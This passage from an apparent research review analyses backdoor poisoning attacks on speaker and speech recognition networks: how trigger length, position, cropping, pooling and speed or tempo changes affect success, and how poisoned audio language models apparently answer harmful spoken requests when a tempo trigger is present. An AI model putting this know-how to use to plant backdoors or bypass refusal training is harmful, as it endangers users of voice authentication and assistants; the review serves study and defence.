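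where $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over random starting times. A trigger that works only at the beginning of a recording fails for most values of $\tau$ and makes the right-hand sum large. Training therefore pushes both the sound and the weights towards a combination that works everywhere. Shi and colleagues add penalties to this process, shape the trigger to resemble an everyday sound, and simulate the distortions that a loudspeaker and a room would introduce.

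The reported average success rate is above 99 per cent when the trigger is inserted digitally, but this average combines spoken commands and speaker recognition, so the rate for speaker recognition alone may differ. The attacker also needs more control than in ordinary poisoning, because the trigger sound must be adjusted as the victim's network trains. A dishonest company that trains the model for a customer can do this, but someone who can only alter the data cannot.

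Fortier and colleagues placed clicks at random positions and succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time with a single target, so poisoning with random positions can work without joint optimisation. They chose random positions because developers slice the audio for training, not to suit live playback. A trigger at a fixed point, such as the end of a recording, is reliable only if the attacker controls that slicing, and an outsider doesn't.

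However, random placement may require an attacker to poison more recordings. Huang and colleagues tested five triggers on spoken commands, and a short noise placed at any position needed the most poisoned recordings. Its shortness is one likely reason, but the network also has to learn to respond to the noise among many different surrounding sounds, and each poisoned recording provides only one or a few examples.

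Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, likewise optimised their trigger to keep working when its starting time or the spoken words change. They tested it on speaker recognition and on hotwords (the phrases that wake a voice assistant), and reported digital success rates above 98.2 per cent. Six researchers, including Shi and Zhang, worked on both attacks, so the two results are not independent. They suggest that a trigger optimised for changes in timing can still succeed very often, at least when software inserts the sound.

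### What random cropping does to a short trigger

Even a precisely placed trigger can be cut out during training, because most speaker networks train on short random crops of recordings. To calculate how often this happens, suppose that a recording lasts 8 seconds, the crop 3 seconds and the trigger 0.22 seconds, the length of Fortier's clicks. Suppose also that the crop and the trigger start at independent random times, with all possible times equally likely.

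If the crop starts at time $s$, it contains the whole trigger when the trigger starts between $s$ and $s+2.78$ seconds. The trigger could have started anywhere in the first 7.78 seconds of the recording, so the chance that it survives whole is

$$\frac{3-0.22}{8-0.22}=\frac{2.78}{7.78}\approx 36\%.$$

Another 5 or 6 per cent of crops contain part of the trigger, and the remaining 59 per cent miss it completely.

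An attacker who always puts the trigger in the same position can do better or much worse than this. The table uses the same lengths and random crops, but with a fixed starting time for the trigger.

| Start of the trigger | Crops that contain all of it |
|---|---|
| Very beginning of the recording | 0% |
| 1 second in | 20% |
| 2 seconds in | 40% |
| Centre of the recording | 56% |
| 1 second before the latest possible start | 20% |
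| Latest possible start, so that it ends with the recording | 0% |

A trigger at the start or end of the recording works badly because a crop contains all of it only if the crop begins at the first instant or finishes at the last. About 4 per cent of crops contain any part of a trigger at the very end. A trigger in the centre works well because crops from most parts of the recording overlap there.

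These numbers depend heavily on the length of the recording. In a 4-second recording, a 3-second crop would keep a randomly placed trigger whole 74 per cent of the time. The numbers also apply only if the attacker poisons the recording before the developers crop it. If the attacker alters segments that are already 3 seconds long, and the developers use them unchanged, every trigger survives. This can easily happen in published experiments. Xiong and colleagues, for example, process all their audio as 3-second segments.

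When a crop misses the trigger, it still has the target's label, so the network trains on ordinary speech from one person labelled as another. In the illustration, with 5 per cent of recordings poisoned and triggers placed randomly, about 3 per cent of all training examples would be of this kind. These examples don't help the network learn the trigger, and they might slightly reduce its accuracy on normal speech.

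If cropping removes the trigger from some poisoned examples, the trigger must also be rarer in clean ones. By the simplified rule of the previous section, $\rho p>(1-\rho)q$, a trigger present in every poisoned example can occur in up to 5.3 per cent of clean ones when the poisoning rate is 5 per cent. If cropping reduces $p$, the share of poisoned examples that contain the trigger, to 0.36, that limit falls to 1.9 per cent. A rare sound would still be well below the limit, but a sound that is fairly common in ordinary recordings, such as a keyboard click, would be more likely to exceed it.

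Repetition partly makes up for the losses, since developers usually draw a new crop in each pass through the data. Xiong and colleagues train for 30 passes. In 30 random crops of an 8-second recording, a randomly placed trigger would appear whole about 11 times on average. A trigger at the very end would appear once or twice, and only in part.

A trigger that alters the whole recording avoids the problem, because every crop contains altered speech. This is clearest for an operation that treats each moment in the same way, such as the frequency-dependent delay that Xiong and colleagues use in GDBACK. Shifting the recording before or after applying the delay gives the same result. On ECAPA-TDNN, they measured a success rate of 99.8 per cent with a shift of 80 milliseconds (eight frames) and 99.7 per cent without it. The shift is too small to make this a demanding test, but theory gives no reason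 to expect a larger one to lower the success rate.

### How much of the average a short sound can change

A trigger that survives cropping must still affect the pooled result. A 0.22-second sound fills only about 7 per cent of a 3-second crop, so to move a plain average as far as an operation on the whole recording does, it must change each frame it covers by nearly 14 times as much.

The x-vector system also pools the standard deviation, which is more sensitive to brief disturbances. Let $m$ be the mean and $v$ the variance of one of the numbers in the frame vectors, and suppose that the trigger adds $a$ to that number in a share $f$ of the frames. If the trigger changes nothing else, then

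$$\text{mean}=m+fa,\qquad \text{variance}=v+f(1-f)a^2.$$

If $v=1$ and the trigger raises its frames by $a=5$, a trigger with $f$ at 7 per cent raises the mean by only 0.37, but it raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.64. A sound lasting 37.5 milliseconds, or a little over 1 per cent of the crop, raises the mean by 0.06 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.14. A short sound can therefore make up for its length by being very unusual, since the effect on the variance grows with the square of $a$.

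Attention-weighted pooling can help much more. Suppose that one channel of ECAPA-TDNN gives each of the $k$ trigger frames $w$ times as much weight as each of the others. Out of $T$ frames in total, the trigger's share of that channel's average becomes

$$\frac{kw}{kw+(T-k)}.$$

If the trigger fills 22 of 300 frames, giving those frames five times the normal weight raises their share of the total weight from 7 to 28 per cent, and ten times the normal weight raises it to 44 per cent. ECAPA-TDNN calculates its weights with an exponential function, so a difference of only 2.3 in the underlying scores produces a tenfold difference in weight. But attention can also weaken the attack. If the network has learnt to give speech more weight and gives the trigger frames a fifth of the normal weight, their share drops below 2 per cent.

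The share of frames that a trigger fills does not fully measure its influence. Frames overlap, and in the x-vector system each frame-level vector depends on up to 15 frames of input, so a 0.22-second sound can influence about 38 vectors, or 13 per cent of the crop. This increase is proportionally much greater for a very short sound. The calculation also leaves out how loud or distinctive the sound is and how many poisoned recordings the network learns from. It does suggest that a long recording can dilute a trigger. If the system pools the entire 8-second recording at test time, without cropping, the 0.22-second sound fills less than 3 per cent of the frames, compared with 7 per cent of each training crop.

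### Varying the length of an inaudible tone

The most systematic measurements of length come from spoken-word recognition. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear, as a trigger in one-second recordings from Speech Commands. They tried eight lengths, from 20 milliseconds to the full second, and placed the tone at the beginning, middle or end. They also split the tone into five equal pieces spread over the recording, keeping the total length the same.

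Koffas and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, which search for local patterns in the sound, and a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order. The convolutional networks had about 285,000 and 6 million weights. The recurrent network had about 181,000 weights and an attention layer. In the main comparison, they poisoned at most 80 recordings for the convolutional networks, so that not every attack would succeed. This was 0.21 per cent of the training data in the 30-word task. They repeated each experiment 15 times.

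The attack's success rate rose roughly in proportion to the tone's length, except where the rate was already high. With 20 poisoned recordings, tones of 250 milliseconds or more were highly effective, but tones of 80 milliseconds or less were not. The short tones did much better with 80 poisoned recordings. In a separate test with at least 200 poisoned recordings, a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording worked almost every time on both convolutional networks. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a shorter tone by poisoning more recordings, and vice versa.

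For long tones, the position hardly mattered. For short ones, each network had its own preferences:

- The small convolutional network did worst with the tone in the middle.
- The large convolutional network did slightly better with it at the beginning.
- The recurrent network did best with it at the end.

Koffas and colleagues explain the small network's result by saying that a trigger works better when it does not overlap with speech. Speech can interfere with a tone far above it in frequency because these networks received cepstral coefficients, a compressed description in which every number combines energy from all the frequency bands in a frame. Speech and the tone therefore change the same numbers. The recurrent network's different result suggests that its way of processing the sequence also matters, and the experiment does not identify a best position for networks in general.

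Breaking the tone into pieces often helped, especially when it was short. The way the software divides sound into frames offers a likely explanation. Because a new 25-millisecond frame starts every 10 milliseconds, a piece of tone only 4 milliseconds long still touches about three frames. If the total length is $d$ milliseconds and there are $n$ pieces, the average number of frames affected is about

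$$\frac{d+25n}{10}.$$

A continuous 20-millisecond tone affects 4.5 frames on average, while the same tone split into five 4-millisecond pieces affects 14.5. With 250 milliseconds of tone, the average rises from 27.5 frames when continuous to 37.5 when broken up. Breaking up the tone adds about ten frames in both cases, which triples the number affected by the short tone but increases the number for the long one by only a third. This agrees with the results for the large convolutional network, where broken-up tones beat continuous ones only at 20 milliseconds. Broken-up tones were substantially better across the short lengths in the small network and clearly better in the recurrent network. Koffas and colleagues report that attacks using short, broken-up tones in less than 0.5 per cent of the training data can succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

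An audible trigger would probably not benefit as much. A frame that contains 4 milliseconds of tone has much less of the trigger's energy than one that contains 20. Even a faint tone at 21 kHz stood out in the experiment, because the recordings had been converted from a sampling rate of 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz and the originals contained nothing above 8 kHz. Fragments of a keyboard click would be mixed with speech at the same frequencies, and a network might not recognise them as the same sound.

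Spreading the pieces out could still help with cropping. If an 8-second recording had five pieces 1.6 seconds apart, starting about 0.8 seconds in, every 3-second crop would contain at least one whole piece, but none would contain all five. The backdoor would then work only if the network could learn to respond to one or two pieces on their own. Koffas and colleagues didn't face this problem because their networks always received the full one-second recording.

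Their recurrent network also shows that attention may not find a brief trigger. It was harder to attack than the convolutional networks, even with up to 160 poisoned recordings. In a model trained on 200 poisoned recordings, with a 20-millisecond tone in the middle, the attention layer had not picked out the tone. They suggest that attention makes such attacks harder. The attention layer in ECAPA-TDNN has a different design and task, so it may behave differently, but the network would still have to learn the large weights in the calculation above, which takes enough poisoned examples.

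An attacker can lengthen an inaudible trigger with almost no added risk that people will notice it, and Koffas and colleagues point out that their tone can last as long as the recording. At high volume, however, people could hear a slight click where the tone began, so a tone split into five pieces would presumably produce up to five clicks. If the trigger is audible, making it longer gives people more time to notice it, so the attacker has to weigh the attack's success against the risk of detection.

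### PaddingBack and the end of the recording

PaddingBack, an attack described in *Evil Operation* (2023), uses one of the shortest triggers in speaker recognition. It adds a set number of samples to the end of the speech, the position most at risk from cropping. The default is 600 samples, which last 37.5 milliseconds at a sampling rate of 16 kHz. In one version, the added samples are all zero, which produces silence. The other uses "wrap" padding, which normally means copying a piece from the start of the recording to the end.

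The tests covered RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1, with 10 per cent of the training data poisoned.

| Network and dataset | Success with silence (%) | Success with wrap padding (%) | Clean accuracy: no attack / silence / wrap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 99.74 | 99.50 | 99.58 / 99.61 / 99.42 |
| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 99.44 | 99.48 | 91.54 / 91.49 / 90.90 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.55 | 98.80 | 99.50 / 99.60 / 99.23 |
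| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 99.87 | 99.54 | 94.69 / 94.37 / 94.07 |

PaddingBack achieved these results with a trigger that fills only about 1 per cent of a 3-second recording. JingleBack's guitar effects, which alter all of the speech, did slightly better on ECAPA-TDNN, with success rates between 99.97 and 99.99 per cent. On RawNet3, PaddingBack beat both guitar effects that the study tested.

Silence may work so well because a run of exact zeros is highly unusual in real recordings, which always contain some background noise. On the simple pooling model, a few extreme frames can noticeably change the standard deviation. This doesn't explain why wrap padding works, since it contains ordinary sound. There, the network might respond to the abrupt join between the end of the speech and the copied piece.

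The results also imply that the networks were regularly trained on the end of each poisoned recording. If they had trained on random 3-second crops of 8-second recordings, with the padding added beforehand, fewer than 1 per cent of those crops would have included any of it. Nearly all the poisoned examples would have been ordinary speech labelled with the wrong speaker, and success rates above 98 per cent would be very hard to explain. The attack therefore seems to depend on how the victim's software selects audio for training, which an attacker who can only alter data does not control.

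That dependence might help to explain why PaddingBack was so much weaker when Xiong and colleagues repeated it. They poisoned 5 per cent of the data, half the original rate, but *Evil Operation* reports that results changed little between 2 and 10 per cent once the rate was above a certain threshold. Xiong and colleagues also kept each recording at its original length, so the padding could not simply extend it. Neither study isolates the effect of fixing the length, and the datasets and training schedules also differed.

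*Evil Operation* argues that padding is unlikely to arouse suspicion because developers commonly use it themselves. But this could also weaken the attack. If developers fill out short recordings with zeros to a fixed length before training, clean recordings with correct labels will end in silence too, and the network will be less likely to associate silence with the target. It would then have to detect the exact length of the padding, which is a much finer distinction. Users with short recordings might also set off the backdoor by accident.

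Attacking through live playback is even harder, because a loudspeaker cannot add digital silence to the end of someone else's recording. *Evil Operation* acknowledges that an over-the-air attack would need further training, including for different positions.

### The evidence on speaker networks

*Evil Operation* also varied the trigger's length from 400 to 800 samples (25 to 50 milliseconds) and found strong results on ECAPA-TDNN throughout. The range was narrow, and success was already so close to its maximum that length could make little difference. These results do not show how short the padding would have to be before the attack failed, or whether a longer trigger would have made the weaker versions that Xiong and colleagues tested work.

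Newer work on speaker recognition adds very little about trigger position or length. Fortier and colleagues (2025) use clicks of a single length, place them at random and do not break down their results by position. Their average success rates could therefore hide positions where the attack works less well, for example near the ends of recordings. Xiong and colleagues (2026) likewise test only one length for each short trigger. Comparing PaddingBack with the longer inserted sound in PBSM would not isolate the effect of length, because PBSM also changes the pitch.

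The claim that longer added sounds work better in speaker recognition therefore rests mainly on the pooling calculation and on Koffas's experiments with spoken words. Both support it, but a speaker network is trained on random crops of long recordings, while a word recogniser receives one complete second, so the size of the effect could be quite different. This is particularly true of ECAPA-TDNN, where attention might give a short click a lot of weight or almost none.

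## Speeding up or slowing down the speech

Changing the speed of a whole recording avoids the problems of where to place a trigger and how long to make it. It takes only ordinary audio software, and the result contains only the speaker's own words. Ye and colleagues claim to be the first to use a change of speed as a backdoor trigger. In Speed Master, they tested one version that changes the pitch along with the duration and another that keeps the pitch.

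### Speed and tempo

A speed change works like playing a vinyl record at the wrong rate. If $x(t)$ is the original signal and $\alpha$ the speed factor, the new signal is

$$y(t)=x(\alpha t).$$

The duration is then $1/\alpha$ times the original, and a component at frequency $f$ moves to $\alpha f$. At Speed Master's default factor of 0.8, a 3-second recording lasts 3.75 seconds, or 1.25 times as long, and every frequency falls to 0.8 times its original value. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz drops to 96 Hz. On the musical scale, the drop is

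$$12\log_2 0.8\approx-3.9\ \text{semitones}.$$

Slowing a recording to 80% of its original speed lowers its pitch by 20%. It also lowers the resonances of the mouth and throat, which give a voice much of its character, by the same proportion, as if the speaker's vocal tract were a quarter longer. A tempo change alters the duration but leaves the pitch and resonances unchanged. *Investigation of Data Augmentation Techniques for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022) likewise lists a change in the spectral envelope (the broad outline of the spectrum, which the resonances shape) for speed but not for tempo.

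For tempo changes, Ye and colleagues name WSOLA ("waveform similarity overlap-add"), an algorithm from 1993. It cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, then lays them down again closer together or further apart. Suppose each window lasts 20 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds in the output. To slow the speech to 0.8 times its tempo, the algorithm must take windows from the original about every 8 milliseconds. A voice at 100 Hz repeats its waveform every 10 milliseconds, so windows taken exactly 8 milliseconds apart would be out of step, and their overlapping parts would partly cancel.

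WSOLA avoids this by letting each window start a little earlier or later than planned. It picks the position where the waveform best matches what originally followed the previous window. If the previous window started at $a_{k-1}$, the output spacing is $H$ and the largest allowed shift is $\Delta$, one way to choose the next starting point $a_k$ is

$$a_k=k\alpha H+\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=\arg\max_{|\delta|\le\Delta}\ \sum_n x(a_{k-1}+H+n)\;x(k\alpha H+\delta+n).$$

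With a maximum shift of 5 milliseconds, the first three windows in the example come from 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds, as in the original. The fourth should come from about 24 milliseconds. The true continuation, at 30, is more than 5 milliseconds away from that, so the algorithm returns to 20, exactly one cycle before 30, where the waveform looks the same. The next two windows come from 30 and 40. By then the algorithm has advanced 40 milliseconds through the original and 50 through the output.

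Finally, the algorithm fades each window in and out so that neighbouring windows blend. In steady voiced sounds, WSOLA slows speech by repeating whole cycles of the voice and speeds it up by leaving some out. The pitch stays the same because each cycle keeps its length.

### Success rates and the effort behind them

Ye and colleagues used a factor of 0.8 for both versions in their main experiment. They poisoned 0.6 per cent of the training data for the speed trigger and 2 per cent for the tempo trigger.

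| Network and dataset | Success with speed (%) | Success with tempo (%) | Clean accuracy: no attack / speed / tempo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 98.87 | 98.72 | 99.58 / 99.24 / 98.91 |
| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 99.40 | 99.49 | 91.74 / 91.26 / 91.63 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.63 | 99.39 | 99.60 / 99.51 / 99.57 |
| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 99.27 | 99.64 | 94.49 / 94.41 / 94.37 |

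The choice of target speaker made little difference. With five other targets on RawNet3, the attack's success rate ranged from 98.40 to 99.67 per cent. However, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the attack performs poorly with clean-label poisoning.

The tempo trigger needed far more poisoned data than the speed trigger to achieve the equally good results in the table. In a set of 10,000 recordings, the attacker would alter 60 for speed and 200 for tempo. When Ye and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on RawNet3 with slowed speech, the speed trigger worked well from about 0.4 per cent and the tempo trigger from about 1.5 per cent. With speech sped up by a factor of 1.3, they worked well from about 0.8 and 2 per cent, respectively.

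They also tried factors from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5 on RawNet3. The factor hardly affected the speed trigger's success rate, but the tempo trigger's fell below 90 per cent at 1.1. They attribute this to 1.1 being a smaller relative change than 0.9, and to a tempo change altering less of the signal than a speed change does. The first reason can be checked in semitones, a logarithmic scale on which halving and doubling the speed are changes of equal size.

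| Factor | Length of a 3-second recording afterwards | Size of the change in semitones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.00 s | −12.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.75 s | −3.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 s | −1.8 |
| 1.1 | 2.73 s | +1.7 |
| 1.3 | 2.31 s | +4.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 s | +7.0 |

The change at 1.1 is about a tenth smaller than the change at 0.9, whose exact counterpart is 1.11. That difference could explain the failure only if success rises steeply around changes of this size. Size also can't explain why the fast triggers needed more poisoned data than the slow ones, since 1.3 is a bigger change than 0.8. RawNet3 seems to have learned slowed speech more easily for some other reason. With WSOLA, the reason may be that a repeated cycle stays in the recording as a near-duplicate of its neighbour, while an omitted cycle leaves only a join.

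### What the network responds to

Changing the speed of speech changes its tempo and shifts every frequency. A tempo change alone required 2.5 to 4 times as much poisoned data and was an unreliable trigger at a factor of 1.1. Much of the speed trigger's effect therefore probably comes from the changes in pitch and resonances.

Pooling over time gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that each frame vector $h$ depended only on the sound at that moment. A perfect tempo change would then have no effect on the average, because

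$$\frac{\alpha}{T}\int_0^{T/\alpha}h(\alpha t)\,dt=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^{T}h(s)\,ds.$$

Slower speech lengthens every sound, but each sound still fills the same share of the recording, so slowing the tempo does not by itself change the mean or standard deviation of $h$ over the frames. A tempo change can therefore change the pooled vector only through layers that combine neighbouring frames, because the transitions between sounds become slower, or through small faults introduced by WSOLA. A speed change, by contrast, alters $h$ in every frame.

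Speaker networks are also especially sensitive to the features that a speed change alters. *A Comprehensive Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for Speaker Recognition* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a speed change moves a recording's speaker embedding. The distance grew as the speed factor moved away from 1, the original speed. On VoxCeleb1, each factor moved most speakers' embeddings by a similar distance, and the distances differed clearly between factors. An attacker wants a trigger with this kind of large, regular effect on everyone's voice.

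There is also some evidence on pitch alone, although it comes from tests on spoken commands. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) describes an attack called pitch boosting and sound masking (PBSM), which still succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time when it raised the pitch without adding the masking sound.

Slowing a recording by resampling may leave another clue. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a speed factor of 0.8 lowers the highest frequencies from 8 kHz to 6.4 kHz, leaving the band above that almost empty in every poisoned recording, whoever is speaking. Speeding the recording up leaves no such gap, which might be why the fast speed trigger needed twice as much poisoned data.

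One of the defence tests by Ye and colleagues fits this idea. When they passed clean speech through a filter that removes high frequencies, accuracy fell to 66.82 per cent for the model with the speed backdoor and 80.94 per cent for the one with the tempo backdoor. The speed model's extra errors might be recordings it mistook for slowed speech, but the study does not show how many were identified as the target speaker. The empty band can't be essential, because the speed trigger also worked at every factor above 1.

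Separating these explanations would require shifting the pitch and resonances without changing the duration, and then filling or removing the top band. Ye and colleagues did neither, but they plotted RawNet3's internal features for ten VoxCeleb1 speakers. Clean recordings formed one group per speaker, while triggered recordings formed a single group regardless of who was talking. With both versions of the trigger, the features therefore mostly reflected the trigger rather than the voice.

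### Whether listeners would notice

Ye and colleagues argue that an altered recording is unlikely to arouse suspicion, because people naturally vary their speaking rate and are used to adjustable playback speeds. They add that listeners would have trouble detecting the change without hearing the original. To support this, they ran 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings through the quality predictors UTMOS and NISQA and counted the scores above 3.

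| Program | Clean speech | Tempo change | Speed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 974 | 913 | 751 |
| NISQA | 925 | 886 | 845 |

The speed change needs less poisoned data than the tempo change but lowers the predicted quality more. It pushed 223 more recordings to a UTMOS score of 3 or below, while the tempo change pushed only 61. Xiong and colleagues later found a milder loss for the same speed factor, with 86.3 per cent of recordings above 3. Ye and colleagues point out that attackers can choose which recordings to use, so they could discard the ones that sound worst.

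These scores don't show whether anyone would notice the change. Zhou and colleagues did listen to altered speech, and heard no noticeable distortion at factors between 0.8 and 1.2. Speed Master's default factor is at the edge of that range, and many of the other factors it tested are outside it. Zhou and colleagues were also checking that the speech was fit for training, which is an easier test to pass than suspicious listeners trying to pick out altered files.

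In practice, people often have something to compare a recording with. Whoever maintains a training set can compare a file with the official copy, and a slowed file will be a quarter longer. A colleague who knows the speaker's normal voice would probably notice a drop in pitch of almost four semitones. The argument is most convincing for a stranger who hears only one recording. It also suits the tempo trigger better, because video and podcast players usually keep the pitch when they change the speed.

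### People who naturally talk slowly or fast

The network has probably learned a trigger narrower than slow speech in general. Ye and colleagues present the variety of natural speaking rates as camouflage, but it also makes slow speech harder to learn as a trigger, because the training data would include many slow talkers with correct labels. By the simplified rule for what a network can learn, a trigger must be 49 times as common in poisoned recordings as in clean ones when the poisoning rate is 2 per cent. Slow speech is surely too common in clean recordings to meet that condition. If ordinary slow speech did activate the backdoor, honest users would sometimes set it off, and an attacker could do so without any software.

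With the speed trigger, the model could be learning the combination of slow speech and lowered resonances, which people don't produce just by talking slowly. With the tempo trigger, it could be learning the evenness of the stretching. People who slow down tend to lengthen their pauses and vowels more than their consonants, whereas WSOLA stretches everything by about the same amount. Backdoors triggered by voice conversion were this narrow, since genuine recordings of the reference speakers never activated them.

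Ye and colleagues report no test with naturally slow or fast talkers. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.67 percentage points on test recordings that must have included a range of speaking rates, which is indirect reassurance. But everyone in those recordings also appeared in the training data, so the network had been trained on correctly labelled examples of each person's normal pace. The worrying case is someone outside the training data who speaks unusually slowly, and the accuracy figure doesn't cover such people.

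Research on another kind of backdoor shows why accidental activation needs to be measured directly. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made one person's natural voice the trigger in models that transcribe speech or respond to it, then counted how often other people's speech activated the backdoor. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, it was activated by 0.34 per cent of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection also used in training, and by 26.12 per cent of recordings from FLEURS, which the model had not been trained on. The FLEURS figure varied widely between training runs, but a test on LibriSpeech alone would have missed the problem. An equivalent test of Speed Master would need unfamiliar speakers with measured speaking rates and would compare how often the backdoored and clean models identify them as the target speaker.

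### When developers change the speed themselves

Developers often alter the speed of training recordings, a technique called speed perturbation. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (2025) calls it perhaps the most popular way to create extra speakers for speaker recognition. The training recipe in *Wespeaker* (2022), a toolkit for speaker embeddings, uses recordings at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times their original speed in equal shares. It treats the altered copies as new speakers because the change in speed also shifts the pitch. *SJTU-AISPEECH System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2022* (2022) used the same two altered speeds to increase the number of training speakers from 5,994 to 17,982.

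Zhou and colleagues tested how much the speed must change before the altered speech should be labelled as a new speaker. Training on VoxCeleb1 without speed perturbation gave an equal error rate of 2.457 per cent. Adding copies at 0.90 and 1.10 times the original speed as new speakers reduced it to 1.760 per cent, but adding copies at 0.95 and 1.05 raised it to 2.776 per cent. They conclude that a 5 per cent change doesn't alter the voice enough, so the new labels force the network to split one person into several. A 10 per cent change is apparently enough, which fits the finding that the speed trigger still works at 0.9 and 1.1.

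Speed perturbation could weaken or strengthen a speed trigger, depending on how the altered copies are labelled and how much their speed is changed. If the developer keeps the original speaker's name on the copies, as Desplanques and colleagues did for tempo, they counteract a matching trigger. At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, the simplified rule allows the attacker's change in only about 2 per cent of clean examples, but with these copies it might appear in a third of them.

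Giving speed-changed speech new speaker labels trains the network to distinguish Ana from "slowed Ana", and so to detect changes of speed. An attacker could exploit that ability. But if the attacker uses the same speed factor as the developer, the correctly labelled examples of "slowed Ana" conflict with the poisoned examples, which label her slowed voice as the target. At a poisoning rate of 0.6 per cent, the correct examples outnumber the poisoned ones by about 166 to 1, and the attack should fail.

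An attacker who uses a speed factor of 0.8 while the developer uses 0.9 and 1.1 might get the benefit without the competition. However, the developer's software would also turn the poisoned recordings, already slowed to 0.8, into copies at 0.72 and 0.88, and label them "slowed target" and "sped-up target". Only a third of the poisoned examples would still link a factor of 0.8 to the target's own label, and the copies at 0.88 would sound much like other people's clean copies at 0.9.

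The outcome then depends on how finely the network distinguishes one factor from another. Ye and colleagues changed the factor used in training, but did not report whether a backdoor planted at 0.8 also responds to 0.9. They also reported no training runs with speed perturbation, so it can't count as a proven defence. Keeping the original labels looks like the safer rule, and for tempo it should do little harm. For speed it could reduce accuracy, since the network would have to treat noticeably different voices as the same person.

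### Changing the rhythm within a recording

Speed Master applies one speed factor to the whole recording, whereas *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) changes the rhythm unevenly. Its software finds the active speech and converts it into spectral frames. To stretch the speech, it repeats randomly chosen frames. For example, repeating half of the frames once makes the speech 1.5 times as long. To squeeze the speech, it merges neighbouring frames at regular intervals. A neural network then turns the frames back into sound, and the software adds silence so that the recording keeps its original length.

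The attacked networks recognise spoken commands or emotions. On the first version of Speech Commands, the attack succeeded at least 99.91 per cent of the time with only 150 to 200 poisoned recordings. A separate test measured how the size of the change affects the success rate, in per cent, for four numbers of poisoned recordings.

| Length of the speech afterwards | 50 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 150 poisoned | 200 poisoned |
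|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 87.56 | 93.45 | 99.97 | 100 |
| 2/3 | 89.92 | 95.52 | 97.75 | 100 |
| 1.2 times | 10.67 | 65.67 | 78.91 | 86.75 |
| 1.5 times | 86.72 | 91.45 | 98.91 | 100 |
| 2 times | 77.99 | 87.85 | 99.10 | 100 |

Small changes in speed are again harder for the model to learn. With 50 poisoned recordings, stretching the speech by a fifth may have had no effect. With ten words, recordings of the target word would make up about a tenth of the total, so if the test included them, even a clean model would show an attack success rate of about 10 per cent. The weak result also suggests that the rhythm itself matters. Every altered recording passed through the same software, so if traces of that software were the trigger, the smallest stretch should have worked about as well as the other changes.

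With 50 or 100 poisoned recordings, shortening the speech to 2/3 or 1/2 of its length worked better here than lengthening it by the same factor, to 1.5 or 2 times. Speed Master reported the opposite, with a larger difference between the two directions. Slowed speech is therefore not generally easier to learn, and its advantage in Speed Master may come from the particular software or the speaker network used there.

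The rhythm changes barely affected automatic speaker verification. Yao and colleagues compared 500 recordings with their altered versions, and a verification network classed the speaker as the same in 98.7 and 97.6 per cent of cases for the two versions of the trigger. This helps to hide the attack but could make it harder to use on speaker recognition. Training a network to identify voices does little to make it represent a change that leaves the voice intact, so the network might need more poisoned data to learn the trigger, as happened with tempo.

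### Speech rate in audio language models

Audio language models, which take in speech and answer in words, can also learn to treat speech rate as a trigger. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the request contained a trigger. Their "speed" trigger uses time-scale modification, so it is a tempo change in the sense used here. They altered 5 per cent of the training portion of a 2,000-item benchmark, which is at most 100 items.

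All three models then refused every harmful request at normal speed and answered every one when the trigger was present. On three other sets of harmful requests, the trigger worked 96 to 100 per cent of the time. These rates are not comparable with Speed Master's, because the models only had to refuse or comply and started with far more general training than a speaker network. But the results do show that a tempo change can be an easy trigger for a network that doesn't depend on simple pooling.

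In Qwen2-Audio, the trigger seems to have depended partly on the pauses. When Lin and colleagues used software to remove everything except speech, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 55 per cent in that model, but was still 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-Omni and 100 per cent in MiniCPM-O. A constant change of volume hardly worked as a trigger in any of the three models, with an average success rate of 4.9 per cent on the same benchmark.

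## Rhythmic loudness changes and tiny delays as triggers

Volume that rises and falls regularly, unlike a constant change of volume, can be an effective trigger, at least in speaker recognition. ASMA, the rhythmic-loudness attack in the earlier comparisons, uses this kind of trigger. Cai and colleagues published it with a second attack, FSMA, which they describe as frequency modulation. GDBACK, an attack by Xiong and colleagues, works on a much smaller time scale, delaying some frequencies in the speech by a few milliseconds.

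### Three cycles of loudness

ASMA multiplies the speech by an envelope, which acts like a hand slowly turning a volume knob up and down:

$$A(t)=a_{\text{centre}}+a_{\text{range}}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n t}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the recording and $n$ is the number of cycles. In the main experiments, $n$ is 3 and the volume varies between 0.3 and 2.0 times the original, so the centre is 1.15 and the range is 0.85. The loudest moments are 16.5 decibels above the quietest, which makes them sound about three times as loud by the usual rule of thumb that every 10 decibels doubles perceived loudness. Cai and colleagues nevertheless call such variations minor.

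The envelope always fits three cycles into the recording, so its rate depends on the recording's length. A 3-second clip gets one cycle per second (1 Hz), while a 12-second recording gets one every four seconds (0.25 Hz). A 3-second training crop from the longer recording holds only three quarters of a cycle. The attacker must know the final length before setting the rate, which is easy with a finished file but not with live speech.

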